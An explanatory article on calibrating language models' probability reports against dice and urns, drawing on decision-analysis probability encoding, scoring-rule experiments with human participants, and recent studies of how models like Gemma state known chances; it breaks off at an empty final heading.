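# Calibrating AI Probability Reports Against Events of Known Chance

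## What does it mean to calibrate a model's probability reports against dice and urns?

Calibrating a language model's probability reports against dice and urns means measuring the error in its reports where the chance is known, and using that error to correct its reports where the chance is unknown. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, will give a probability for almost anything a user asks about. Suppose a user describes an urn with nine red balls and one blue ball and asks how likely a red draw is. The chance is 90%, but over many questions of this kind the model's answers average 79%. Later the same model reports a 79% chance that a certain bill will pass a parliament. The proposal is to read that 79% as 90%, because the model reports 79% on average when the chance is known to be 90%.

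Those numbers are invented. Economists and decision analysts have made similar corrections to people's reports, but no published study appears to have run the whole procedure on a language model. Existing research addresses parts of the procedure.

The urn draw is a known-chance event, meaning its probability follows from the description of a random device, such as an urn, a die or a random number generator. The vote is an unknown event, one with no agreed objective chance. A probability report is any output that someone reads as the model's probability for an event. The correction curve is the function f that maps the true chance c to the report r, so r = f(c). In the example, f(0.90) = 0.79. Correcting a report means applying the inverse of f, which maps 0.79 back to 0.90.

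"Calibration" usually means something slightly different in this literature. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events it gives probability p, a share p occur:

Pr(event occurs | report = p) = p, for every p.

Calibration in this sense doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The dice procedure is calibration in the instrument maker's sense, as when someone puts a thermometer in ice water, sees that it reads two degrees, and subtracts two from later readings. A model could pass every dice test and still give badly calibrated forecasts about elections.

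### Four reports on one coin

We can look for a model's probability in more than one place. For example, a model might be told in its prompt that a coin lands heads on 70% of tosses. The readings below are again invented.

- A stated probability is a number the model writes in answer to a question about how likely something is. Here it writes "70%".
- A token probability comes from the model's output layer, which gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. The prompt ends with "Next outcome:" and the layer puts 0.93 on "heads".
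- A sampling frequency is how often an outcome appears when a user asks the model many times to produce one. In 1,000 separate conversations the model "tosses" the coin and answers "heads" 880 times.
- A choice between bets gives a probability indirectly. The model can have a prize if the coin lands heads, or the same prize if a red ball comes out of an urn of 100 balls. It picks the coin while the urn holds 66 red balls or fewer and the urn from 67 upwards, which puts its probability for heads at about two thirds.

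A small change to the prompt is enough to switch from one kind of report to another. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a coin with an unknown but fixed probability of heads. One prompt asks for the probability of heads on the next toss as a whole-number percentage, another asks for the expected number of heads in 100 more tosses, and a third ends at "Next outcome:" so that the researchers can read the next token. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) uses sampling frequencies instead and has models produce draws from a target distribution. If the answer is one word and the sampling is not adjusted, the sampling frequency estimates the token probability. This is no longer simply the case when the model reasons before answering or when the same answer can be worded in many ways.

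Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) drew an early version of these distinctions in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They separated three kinds of probability that a model's answer is correct. The "verbalized" probability is stated in the model's output, such as "61%". The "answer logit" is the token probability of the answer itself, and the "indirect logit" is the token probability of the word "True" placed after the answer. They trained GPT-3 to give verbalized and indirect-logit reports on addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, the verbalized reports had the lowest mean squared error, 22.0 (in percentage terms) against 33.7 for the indirect logit and 37.4 for the untrained answer logit. On multiplication and division the order reversed, with 15.5 for the verbalized reports, 11.7 for the indirect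 logit and 10.4 for the answer logit. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that one kind of report is best on every task.

Another problem with token probabilities, which Lin and colleagues pointed out, is that they attach to strings of words, and one claim can be worded in many ways. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical illustration. Given one prompt, a model puts 0.45 on the phrase "urgent review" and 0.15 on "immediate escalation". When the prompt is reworded with the same information, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the total for the shared meaning is still 0.60. That total is the probability that the model uses urgent language. Dixon does not assume that it equals the probability that the patient's case is urgent, which is 0.51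 in the illustration.

So each kind of report needs its own correction curve. A curve fitted to a model's stated probabilities has no obvious use for correcting its token probabilities, even for the same coin.

### Events in the world and the model's own answers

An unknown event can be something in the world, such as an election result or next year's inflation, or it can be whether an answer the model has given, or is about to give, is correct. All the probability reports that Lin and colleagues studied were about correctness. So are those in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025), which asks a model whether it can answer a question accurately before it tries, and takes the token probability of "Yes" as its confidence.

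Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, spell out why the difference matters. A mathematics problem contains no randomness, so a perfect system would always answer correctly, with confidence 1.0. Weather and markets do contain randomness, and even an excellent forecaster would be left with a probability. (For a yes-or-no forecast the two kinds of event merge, since the probability that "yes, the bill will pass" is correct just is the probability that the bill passes.)

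There is also less practical need for dice when scoring correctness, because anyone with an answer key can already do it for thousands of questions at a time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, report that sampling-based confidence is remarkably well calibrated in base models, meaning models that have only learned to predict text. Training them to follow instructions or having them reason step by step breaks this calibration. If later training can spoil a model's calibrated reports, then perhaps some of the error arises in the reporting, and a correction curve could undo it. But the training may equally have changed whatever the reports were based on, and this evidence cannot distinguish the two explanations.

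### Chance and missing knowledge

Dice are useful for calibration because their probabilities appear to be objective. A probability can measure someone's uncertainty, but PhilPapers' *chance and objective probability* describes some probabilities as appearing to be objective features of the world, such as the one-in-six chance that a well-made die lands on a given side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) likewise separates an agent's degree of confidence from a physical concept of probability that holds whatever anyone thinks. Three of a fair die's six faces are even, so by symmetry the chance of an even number is 3/6.

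The bridge from chance to confidence is a rule that the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle. In simplified form it reads

C(A | ch(A) = x) = x,

where C is a rational agent's initial degree of belief and ch is objective chance. An agent who knows only that the chance of red is 90% should be 90% confident of red. The rule lapses if the agent has inside information, for instance if it somehow knows how the toss came out. A prompt that describes an urn and nothing else leaves no room for such information, which is what lets an experimenter treat 90% as the right answer before any ball leaves the urn. The Principle is a rule for rational agents, though. That a given language model obeys it is an assumption, and the whole method leans on it.

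Machine-learning researchers make a related distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) uses a fair coin as its example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no further data would allow a better prediction than 50%. An urn whose mixture nobody has disclosed adds epistemic uncertainty, which a look inside would remove. Most unknown events involve much missing knowledge. The bill's prospects, for example, depend on promises already made in private, and a better-informed forecaster would give a different probability.

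There is also no agreed chance to compare that number with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the 2020 US presidential election among events that are "in a strong sense unrepeatable", so no frequency of repeats can supply its probability. One could count similar elections, but the result depends on which elections count as similar. Elections with an incumbent and elections in a recession give different frequencies, and the same election can belong to both groups. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, describe this as an obstruction to estimating any single individual probability. Researchers can therefore check calibration on events of unknown chance only across a group of them.

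### The contrast with ordinary recalibration

Researchers usually calibrate a forecaster using past real-world questions rather than dice. They collect its forecasts on resolved questions, measure how often the events at each forecast level happened, and adjust new forecasts to match. Dai and colleagues did this with 11,355 resolved questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. One of their methods, Platt scaling, adjusts every forecast with the same two-parameter S-shaped curve. They fitted the parameters on 1,917 questions and tested the result on 1,614 later ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between forecasts and the share of events that occurred, fell from 0.104 to 0.034.

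This takes so many questions because each one gives only a yes or a no. Suppose a model has given 79% to a hundred events and 90 of them happened. The standard error on that 90% is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or three percentage points, so the true rate could easily lie between 84% and 96%. Those hundred questions also cover only one level of report. With an urn question, the chance is known to be exactly 0.90, so only the noise in the model's reports has to be averaged out.

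Recalibration also depends on having the right kind of questions. The same study applied its Platt curves to 3,208 questions from another platform, Kalshi. For the model Qwen3-32B, Platt scaling had lowered the error on the original test questions from 0.111 to 0.079, but on Kalshi it raised the error from 0.097 to 0.148. A calibrator that also used the text of each question lowered the Kalshi error to 0.059. One plausible reason Platt scaling failed is that the Kalshi questions were harder. The model's raw forecasts fell on the correct side of 50% for about 80% of the original questions but only about 60% of the Kalshi ones, and a curve fitted to the easier set would reflect the model's higher accuracy there. A curve fitted to dice questions contains no such information, so it cannot fail in that way. But it may transfer poorly for another reason, since questions about dice and urns differ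 more from real forecasting questions than the two sets of real questions differ from each other.

The two methods also correct different errors. A reporting distortion is the gap between the probability an agent acts on or represents and the one it reports. A belief error is the gap between that same underlying probability and the frequency with which such events occur. Suppose that on political questions a model represents 90% and writes 79%, while such events happen 70% of the time. Recalibration would move the 79% to 70%. The dice curve would move it to 90%, which matches what the model represents but is a worse forecast. This could happen in practice, since Dai and colleagues found the models' stated forecasts already overconfident, and a correction that made them more extreme would move them further from the observed frequencies.

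### Why use known chances at all?

Calibrating against dice and urns is attractive because it is fast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the gold standard as asking a forecaster unresolved questions, waiting for them to resolve and then scoring the answers. This can take years for something like a US election, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes. A common shortcut is to use questions that resolved after the model's training data ends. This works only if the model gets no information about the outcomes, for example through a web search, and it can't be used for a question about 2040.

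Some forecasting questions have no observable outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of how many people would have died of COVID-19 under a mask mandate that a government did not impose. For such questions, the paper proposes rewarding skilled human forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group.

Another way to avoid waiting for outcomes is to test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) checks, among other rules, that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to one. Consistency correlated with accuracy across the forecasters tested, but adjusting a forecaster's answers to be more consistent did not improve its forecasts. Such checks can also miss the distortion in the opening example. A model that writes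 79% where it represents 90%, and 21% where it represents 10%, always passes the negation check, but an urn question would expose the distortion.

### What has to hold

The proposal rests on two links, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The curve is measurable and useful only if the model's reports rise with the true chance, stay reasonably steady when the wording changes, and differ from the chance by enough to be worth correcting. If a model divides nine by ten and writes "90%", its curve is a straight line, and correcting with that curve leaves its 79% forecast for the bill unchanged. Reports can also be too distorted for the true chance to be recovered. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a study from the AI company Kensho, has GPT-4o complete a sentence about a marble drawn from a bag of 99 red and 98 blue ones. GPT-4o puts 99.7% of its token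 probability on red, where the chance is 50.3%. If a near-even draw already gives 99.7%, almost no room is left above it to distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% chance.

Dixon comes closest to showing that this link can hold. The study fits a map from phrase probabilities to reference probabilities, some of which are exact because they come from simulations, and the map recovers the reference values on new cases for two models. But the new cases came from the same experimental design as the ones used for fitting.

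The curve must also transfer from events of known chance to events of unknown chance. This requires the distortion to depend on the probability and not on the source of the uncertainty, but people are known to treat equal probabilities differently depending on their source. A more basic worry for a language model is that it may get its urn number by simple division and its number for the bill in a quite different way. The urn curve would then describe a step the model didn't use when it reported on the bill.

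## How did economists and decision analysts use known chances to measure human beliefs?

Researchers have used known chances to measure people's beliefs for at least half a century, in two ways. In matching, the researcher finds the known chance at which a person is indifferent between betting on it and betting on the unknown event, and takes that chance as the person's probability for the event. Correction uses the procedure from the opening example, with a separate curve for each person.

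### Matching with a wheel or an urn

Decision analysts help organisations choose under uncertainty, and they often need probabilities from experts who have never put a number on their opinions. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes how the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute obtained these probabilities. One standard tool was a probability wheel, a disc with two coloured sectors of adjustable size and a pointer that lands on one of them after a spin.

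Suppose a company wants its chief engineer's probability that a new plant will open on time. The analyst describes two bets with the same prize. One wins if the plant opens on time, and the other wins if the pointer on a wheel lands on orange. The engineer prefers to bet on the plant when orange covers half the wheel, but on the wheel when orange covers 80%. The analyst adjusts the sectors until the engineer has no preference, which happens at 65% orange, and records 65% as the engineer's probability. The analyst can also use an urn of 100 balls and change the number of red ones.

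The engineer never has to state a number. Keeping the prize the same in both bets also removes most of what could distort the answer. Let U be the value a person puts on money, and let w be a probability weighting function, which allows for the fact that people don't always give a 65% chance exactly 65% of the weight in a decision. If B is the engineer's belief about the plant, c is the orange share and x is the prize, the two bets are worth

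w(B)U(x) + (1 − w(B))U(0) and w(c)U(x) + (1 − w(c))U(0).

These are equal only when w(B) = w(c), and so only when B = c. The analyst does not need to know U or w. The argument assumes that w is the same on both sides, which fails if people weigh a wheel spin differently from an equally likely event in the world.

Matheson and Stael von Holstein (1978) later produced a *Probability Encoding Manual* for the US Advanced Research Projects Agency. Analysts can also use the wheel for quantities such as next year's oil price. They can fix the wheel at, say, 25% and vary the price until the expert is indifferent, or fix the price and find the probability. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* reports an experiment in which fixing the quantity gave slightly but consistently better results, including on accuracy, and most participants preferred it.

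### Matching with real money

The engineer's bets are imaginary, so nothing rewards a careful answer. In 2009 the economist Edi Karni proposed a version with real prizes, which also replaces the series of choices with a single report:

1. The participant reports a probability r for the event.
2. A computer draws a number z between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. If z is below r, the participant gets a bet on the event, which pays a large prize if the event occurs and a small one if it doesn't.
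4. Otherwise the participant gets a lottery that pays the large prize with probability z and the small one with probability 1 − z.

Suppose someone believes the event has a 65% chance but reports 80%. If z is 0.70, they get the bet, which they think has a 65% chance of winning, but an honest report would have given them a lottery with a 70% chance. Reporting too low can also hurt them. If they report 50% and z is 0.60, they get a lottery with a 60% chance instead of the bet they rate at 65%. When z falls outside the gap between report and belief, the misreport changes nothing. Honesty is therefore never worse than misreporting and sometimes better. This is true whatever the person's attitude to risk, because the report affects only their chance of winning the large prize.

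The incentive to report truthfully is weak, though. For someone with belief p who reports r, the overall chance of the large prize is rp + (1 − r²)/2. This is highest at r = p, and a misreport lowers it by (r − p)²/2, so being ten percentage points off reduces the chance by half a percentage point. Participants also have to understand the procedure. Offerman and Palley (2015) note in *Lossed in translation* that experimental subjects have struggled with mechanisms of this type, and that comparisons with other ways of paying for beliefs have given mixed results.

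*Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares two forms of Karni's mechanism in the laboratory. In the "declarative" form, participants state a number, as above. In the "clock" form, the known chance changes step by step until the participant is ready to switch bets. When the group included enough naive participants, the clock measured beliefs more accurately. It censored some of the naive answers, and participants were more likely to follow the honest strategy under it. The clock is closer to the analyst's wheel because participants make a simple comparison instead of stating a number.

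### Paying for accuracy

Matching builds a known chance into every question. It is often quicker to ask for a probability and pay the person according to how close it comes to what happens. The quadratic scoring rule does this. For a report r on some statement, the score is

10,000 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if the statement is true, and
10,000 × (1 − r²) if it is false.

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-bayesians*, used a scoring rule under which a report of 30% earns 5,100 points if the statement is true and 9,100 if it is false. They gave participants a table of the scores and explained it using snowfall in Amsterdam. If it snowed in March in 35 of 100 years, someone who reported 30% every year would earn 35 × 5,100 + 65 × 9,100 = 770,000 points. Someone who reported 35% every year would earn 772,500, and no other fixed report would earn more.

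The same holds for any belief p. The average score for a report r, in units of 10,000 points, is p(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)(1 − r²). Its slope with respect to r is 2(p − r), so the average is highest when r = p.

This means that someone who cares only about the average score does best by reporting their true belief. Most people also care about risk. Someone who is 76% sure of a statement and reports 76% will score 9,424 if it is true and 4,224 if it is false. Reporting 70% changes those scores to 9,100 and 5,100. The lower report loses 324 points if the statement is true and gains 876 if it is false, while the average score drops only from 8,176 to 8,140. A risk-averse person will accept a slightly lower average to narrow the gap between the two outcomes. Reporting 50% removes the gap entirely and guarantees 7,500 points. Risk aversion therefore pulls reports toward 50%, whether the belief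 is above or below it, even when the person has a clear belief and no wish to hide it.

### From the report back to the belief

Offerman and colleagues worked out how to undo the pull. Take a report above one half, so that the person does better if the statement is true. With scores in units of 10,000 points, the person picks r to maximise

w(B) U(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − w(B)) U(1 − r²).

At the best r, a small change in the report gains as much in one case as it loses in the other:

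w(B) (1 − r) U′(1 − (1 − r)²) = (1 − w(B)) r U′(1 − r²),

where U′ is marginal utility, the value of a little more money. Solving for the weight on the belief gives

w(B) = r / ( r + (1 − r) · U′(1 − (1 − r)²) / U′(1 − r²) ).

If money is worth the same at every level, the ratio of marginal utilities is 1 and the formula reduces to w(B) = r. For a risk-averse person, extra money is worth less when the score is already high, so the ratio is below 1 and w(B) is larger than r.

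For example, let the value of money be its square root, so that U′(x) = 1/(2√x), and leave out probability weighting, so that w(B) = B. A report of 70% leads to scores of 0.91 or 0.51. The ratio of marginal utilities is √(0.51/0.91), or about 0.749, and

B = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.749) ≈ 0.757.

The 70% report corresponds to an underlying belief of about 76%. By the same formula, a report of 60% corresponds to a belief of 63%, 80% to 87%, and 90% to 95%.

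Probability weighting can matter even more. Offerman and colleagues use the family w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α), where α and β set the shape of the curve. With illustrative values of α = 0.65 and β = 1, and still assuming square-root utility, the belief behind a 70% report rises from 76% to 87%.

So the right correction depends heavily on U and w, which differ from person to person. Known chances let the experimenter find the correction without measuring either one. When the event is a roll of the dice, the experimenter knows B and can see what the person reports. Suppose someone reports 70% when the chance is 76%. The difference may come from utility, weighting or a mixture of the two. As long as the same mixture affects this person's report of 70% for a share price, the belief behind that report is also 76%.

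This is the correction curve of the previous section. Offerman and Palley call the approach precise and elegant because it needs no theory of how people make risky decisions. They also call it laborious because every participant must give reports at many known chances. For language models, avoiding such a theory matters more than the labor, because they have no obvious utility function for money.

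### Stock prices and dice

Offerman and colleagues ran an experiment in two parts. In the first, each participant made 100 judgments about historical stock prices. For each judgment, the participant saw the price of an unnamed stock on the Amsterdam exchange from January to June of an unnamed year, and gave the probability that its price on 31 December was inside a marked range. In the second part, the same participant made 20 judgments about two ten-sided dice, which together gave a number from 1 to 100. For example, the participant gave the probability that the number would be between 1 and 25.

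Participants typed a whole percentage, saw the corresponding scores, and could change their minds before confirming. According to the instructions, there was no right or wrong answer, even for the dice, and participants should choose what they liked best. This mattered because if people treat the dice questions as an arithmetic test and write down 25%, the experimenter learns nothing about how they report when money is at risk.

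Three versions of the experiment varied the payment and the wording. In the first, ONE, the experimenters picked one of the 120 judgments at random and paid a euro for every 500 points, so a single answer could be worth up to €20. In the second, ALL, they added up all 120 scores and paid a euro for every 60,000 points. The maximum was still €20, but no answer was worth more than about 17 cents, and good and bad luck could cancel out. In the third, ALLnp, they paid participants as in ALL but asked them to "report a number" and avoided the word "probability."

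Participants answered one half too often when judging the dice, which the square-root example doesn't predict. Looking back at the data, Offerman and Palley count 93 participants who each made 20 judgments of known chances from 5% to 100%. One half was the right answer 5% of the time, but participants gave it 15.3% of the time.

Offerman and Palley say the method recovers beliefs from reports other than one half. The evidence for the stock judgments has to be indirect, because nobody can look up what a participant believed about a share price.

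The size of the distortion varies between experiments. In *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, an earlier study with 21 participants, Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) found hardly any. They measured each person's curve with nine decision sheets. Each sheet listed 21 gambles, one for each report from 0% to 100% in steps of five, with the two payoffs that the scoring rule attaches to that report. A roll of a ten-sided die, with stated chances, decided which payoff the person received. If someone facing an 80% chance chose the payoffs for a 70% report, then a 70% report from that person meant 80%.

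Sonnemans and Offerman joined the nine points with straight lines and read the corrected beliefs off the result. For one participant, known chances of 60% and 70% corresponded to reports of 62.5% and 77.5%, so a report of 70% became

60 + 10 × (70 − 62.5)/(77.5 − 62.5) = 65%.

This participant's reports were too high in that range, not too close to one half. Across the 18 people whose curves were usable, 79% of the corrected beliefs were within five percentage points of the original reports. (The other three had curves that fell as the chance rose, and Sonnemans and Offerman excluded them.)

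The payment scheme may explain why the correction changed so little. Participants in 2001 earned money on every decision, so each one was a small gamble among many. In the later experiment by Offerman and Palley, a single random round decided the whole payment, and the pull toward one half was large. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, a curve measured under one payment scheme may be wrong under another, even for the same person and dice.

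### When many beliefs give the same report

The surplus of 50% reports is a more serious problem than the mild distortion in the square-root example. That distortion is easy to reverse because each belief leads to a different report. If many beliefs all lead to a report of 50%, the curve is flat across those beliefs and can't be inverted there.

Probability weighting alone can lead people with different beliefs to report 50%. As r falls to 0.5, the two scores become equal, the ratio of marginal utilities goes to 1, and the formula gives w(B) = 0.5. With the weighting function used above, w only reaches 0.5 at a belief of about 57%, so someone whose belief is between 50% and 57% has no reason to report anything above 50%. The same holds below one half, so every belief from 43% to 57% produces a report of 50%.

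Offerman and Palley attribute most of the effect to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In their model a person compares the payoff with what they expected when they made the report. They rescale the quadratic rule so that a report of 50% always scores 0. Someone who is 70% sure can then do the following:

- Report 70%, for a score of 0.64 or −0.96. The average is 0.16, but if losses weigh 2.4 times as much as gains, the gamble is worth −0.17 to this person.
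- Report 60%, for a score of 0.36 or −0.44. The average is 0.12 and the gamble is worth −0.05.
- Report 50%, for a certain 0.

The last option is the best of the three. At this level of loss aversion, with no other distortion, the flat stretch runs from 1/(1 + 2.4) to 2.4/(1 + 2.4), or about 29% to 71%. Within that range, someone who thinks a bill will probably fail and someone who thinks it will probably pass would both report 50%, and no amount of data on dice would let a researcher tell their beliefs apart afterwards.

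Where a participant's curve was flat, Sonnemans and Offerman assigned the average chance along the flat stretch. One participant's curve was flat from 90% to 100%, so they read that participant's report of 100% as 95%. The error on a stretch that short can't exceed five percentage points. The same rule applied to a stretch from 29% to 71% would give 50% and could be wrong by 21 points.

A flat stretch can also be hard to see in averaged reports. In Offerman and Palley's data under the ordinary quadratic rule, the median report is flat over a wide region around one half, but the average report rises with the chance because some participants report 50% while others give more extreme answers. A curve fitted to the averages would look invertible, and a researcher would then use it to correct people whose own reports carry no information in that range. The same could happen with a language model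 if the researcher averages over many prompts and the model answers 50% to most of them.

### Changing the payments

Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic proper scoring rules to measure ambiguity and subjective beliefs*, proposed a repair that keeps the correction curve but adds a fixed amount to one of the two payoffs. If the experimenter adds 10,000 points whenever the statement is true, a report of 50% earns 17,500 points for a true statement and 7,500 for a false one, so it is no longer a safe choice. The bonus also removes the flat stretch, which arose because the better and worse outcomes switched places in the middle of the scale. With the bonus, the person is better off with a true statement whatever they report. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so someone who cares only about the average score still does best by reporting honestly.

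The raw reports may look worse under this rule. With square-root utility and the 10,000-point bonus, someone who is exactly 50% sure would report about 41%. But the curve now rises along its whole length, so the experimenter can use dice questions to measure the shift and undo it. In 2015, Offerman and Palley noted that Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker had not yet tested their method in an experiment.

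Offerman and Palley tried to make correction unnecessary with a loss-adjusted rule, which divides every negative score by a factor L. If losses weigh 2.4 times as much as gains and nothing else distorts the choice, setting L to 2.4 cancels the effect, so a person who is 70% sure does best to report 70%. Using published averages for loss aversion, the curvature of utility and probability weighting, they calculated that L = 3.7 should suit the general population.

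They tested this on 183 undergraduates in Amsterdam. In each of 20 rounds, participants gave the probability that a random whole number from 0 to 100 would fall between 0 and some upper limit. One round determined the payment, which ranged from €3 to €15. Three groups had L fixed at 1 (the ordinary quadratic rule), 1.5 and 3.7 respectively, and in all three a report of 50% guaranteed €12. In a fourth group, each participant first chose among 12 coin-flip gambles and then got a value of L based on that choice.

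| Rule | Average error (percentage points) | Reports of exactly 50% | Reports of 50% when the chance was about 45% or 55% | Average pull toward 50% (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 12.9 | 39.8% | 62.2% | 12.0 |
| L = 1.5 | 8.5 | 23.5% | 39.3% | 5.7 |
| L = 3.7 | 7.9 | 10.1% | 22.8% | −1.0 |
| Individual L | 9.4 | 16.0% | 24.0% | 3.9 |

Only one report in 20 should have been 50%, but under the ordinary rule two in five were, and six of the 45 participants gave 50% in every round. With L = 3.7, the systematic bias toward 50% disappeared, and the average report almost equalled the true chance across the whole scale. Individual reports were still off by 7.9 percentage points on average, which is a lot when participants could work out the true chance by counting.

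Fitting L to each person did no better than using 3.7 for everyone. Offerman and Palley suggest that a single choice among gambles may have measured loss aversion too roughly. A correction based on a poor estimate for the individual can be worse than one based on a good estimate of the average. Anyone deciding whether to fit a separate curve to every model and prompt would face the same trade-off.

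The shared value overcorrects people who aren't loss-averse. Under L = 3.7, someone who is 60% sure and cares only about their average score does best by reporting about 85%. In the group with individual values, 14% made the choice a risk-neutral person would make.

All 20 rounds used known chances. The experiment therefore shows that the adjusted rule gets people to report a chance they can work out, but not how well the rule works for a share price or an election.

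Researchers can also avoid a distortion that payments create by not paying for accuracy. *Belief Elicitation: A Horse Race among Truth Serums* compared five incentive schemes with simply asking people what they thought would happen in a two-player game. The five schemes did not differ from one another, and simply asking was just as accurate. In a second experiment, Sonnemans and Offerman asked participants to estimate how much of a wheel was blue and let them request up to 20 slow test spins. They detected no difference in effort or accuracy between people paid a flat fee and people paid by the quadratic rule.

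A language model answering an ordinary question is not shown a payoff table either. Its reports may still be distorted, but there is no reason to expect them to be pulled toward 50% as human reports are, and researchers cannot use the human curve to correct them.

### A corrected belief can still be wrong

The first experiment by Sonnemans and Offerman also shows how much error can remain after a correction. A computer picked a coin from an urn with equal numbers of fair and false coins, tossed it 20 times and showed participants the results. A false coin repeated its previous outcome with probability 0.7. The participants reported the probability that the coin was false.

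This question has a right answer, but most people can't work it out in their heads. After the first toss there are 19 chances for the coin to repeat itself. If it does so k times, the odds that it is false are

(0.7/0.5)^k × (0.3/0.5)^(19 − k) to 1.

With 11 repeats, the probability of a false coin is about 40%, and with 12 it is about 61%. Participants tended to treat streaks as evidence of a false coin even when a fair coin could easily have produced them.

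Across all the series that participants saw, the right answer averaged 45.9% and the reports averaged 60.8%. After Sonnemans and Offerman corrected each person's reports with that person's own curve, the average fell to 60.3%. In the terms of the previous section, about half a percentage point of the average error was reporting distortion and more than 14 points were belief error. Even a perfect correction would have left those 14 points in place, because the method is meant only to recover people's beliefs, not to make them accurate.

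## What probabilities do language models state when the chance is known?

Recent language models usually state a known chance correctly if they can work it out before answering, while small models that answer without any working are often far off. Both results are a problem for a correction curve, because correct answers leave no error to correct, and the errors in wrong answers may come from arithmetic rather than from how the model reports probabilities.

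### Dice questions without any working

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma-2-9b, a small open model from Google, 1,728 questions about dice. Some were about the chance of a single result, such as a 5 on a six-sided die. Others were about the chance that the sum of several rolls would fall above or below some number. The researchers told the model to give only "an intuitive probability judgment", so it could not calculate in writing. Each question was paired with one about the complementary event, such as rolling anything other than a 5. Another 480 questions used combinations of dice that were not in the first set, such as six rolls of a six-sided die.

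Gemma's answers had a correlation of 0.80 with the true chances on the first set and 0.73 on the second. Its typical errors were still large, at 25 and 30 percentage points (mean squared errors of 0.060 and 0.093). Even the best straight-line correction would leave 36% (1 − 0.80²) of the variance in the true chances unexplained on the first set and 47% on the second. A correction curve can remove the error that all reports at a given level share, but not the part that differs from one report to another.

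The answers for an event and its complement should sum to one, but the sums were off by an average of 0.13 on the first set and 0.14 on the second. Dividing each answer by the total for its pair made the pairs sum to one but did not make the answers more accurate. Llama-3.1-8b, a similar-sized model from Meta, did worse on the first set. Its sums were off by an average of 0.24, and its correlation was only 0.67.

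Zhu and colleagues also tried putting both events into one prompt and having Gemma reason before answering. The two probabilities in each pair then summed to almost exactly 1, and on the 480 new questions the correlation rose from 0.73 to 0.81. The mean squared error was still 0.07, a typical miss of about 26 percentage points, so a model can pass the negation check on every pair and still give dice probabilities that are far off.

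### Looking for the probability inside the model

A correction curve is meant to undo errors that arise in reporting, so it matters whether Gemma internally represented a better probability than the one it wrote. Zhu and colleagues looked for one in the model's embeddings. An embedding here is the list of numbers in the final layer, after the model has processed the question, that it uses to compute the next token.

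Their method relies on log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The log-odds of a 90% chance are 2.2 and those of a 10% chance are −2.2, so an event and its complement always have opposite log-odds. Training alternates between two steps:

1. One network compresses an embedding into ten numbers, and a second network rebuilds the embedding from them.
2. The researchers flip the sign of the first of the ten numbers, leave the other nine alone, and train the networks to produce the embedding of the complementary question.

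If this works, the first number z behaves like log-odds, and eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ) turns it into a probability, apart from a scaling constant. The networks never receive the true chances or Gemma's written answers.

On the new dice questions, the sum of the recovered probabilities for complementary events differed from one by only 0.04. But the recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the written answers. Their mean squared error was 0.101, compared with 0.093 for the written answers, and the two sets of probabilities had a correlation of 0.90. If Gemma had represented the right chances and misstated them in writing, the recovered probabilities should have been much closer to the truth, so most of the error seems to have been present before Gemma wrote anything.

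In one contrary result, Zhu and colleagues used the embeddings from layer 37 instead of the final layer, 41, and the correlation with the true chances on the first set of questions was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the final layer and 0.80 for the written answers. Some information about the chance may therefore get lost in the last few layers, but the evidence is weak because layer 37 was the best of nine layers and its correlation was measured on the same questions that trained the networks.

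The recovered probabilities were reversed in layer 25 and the earlier layers tested, with a correlation of −0.76 at layer 25. This is probably because the method treats an event and its complement alike, so it can't determine which sign means "likely". A few questions with known answers would be enough to identify the correct sign.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, fitting a linear probe to the true chances. The probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, with weights chosen to match the log-odds of the true chance. It fitted the first set of dice questions perfectly, with a correlation of 1.0. On the new dice, its correlation was −0.13 and its mean squared error was 0.47, whereas answering 50% to every question would give an error of at most 0.25.

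The probe probably overfit. Each Gemma-2-9b embedding contains 3,584 numbers, and the first set had 3,456 questions, including the complements. With more weights than questions, a weighted sum can match almost any targets, including random ones. A correction curve with one or two parameters is much less likely to overfit. Still, the probe's failure shows that a perfect fit on one set of dice does not guarantee a good fit even on other dice.

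### Reports that shrink toward the middle

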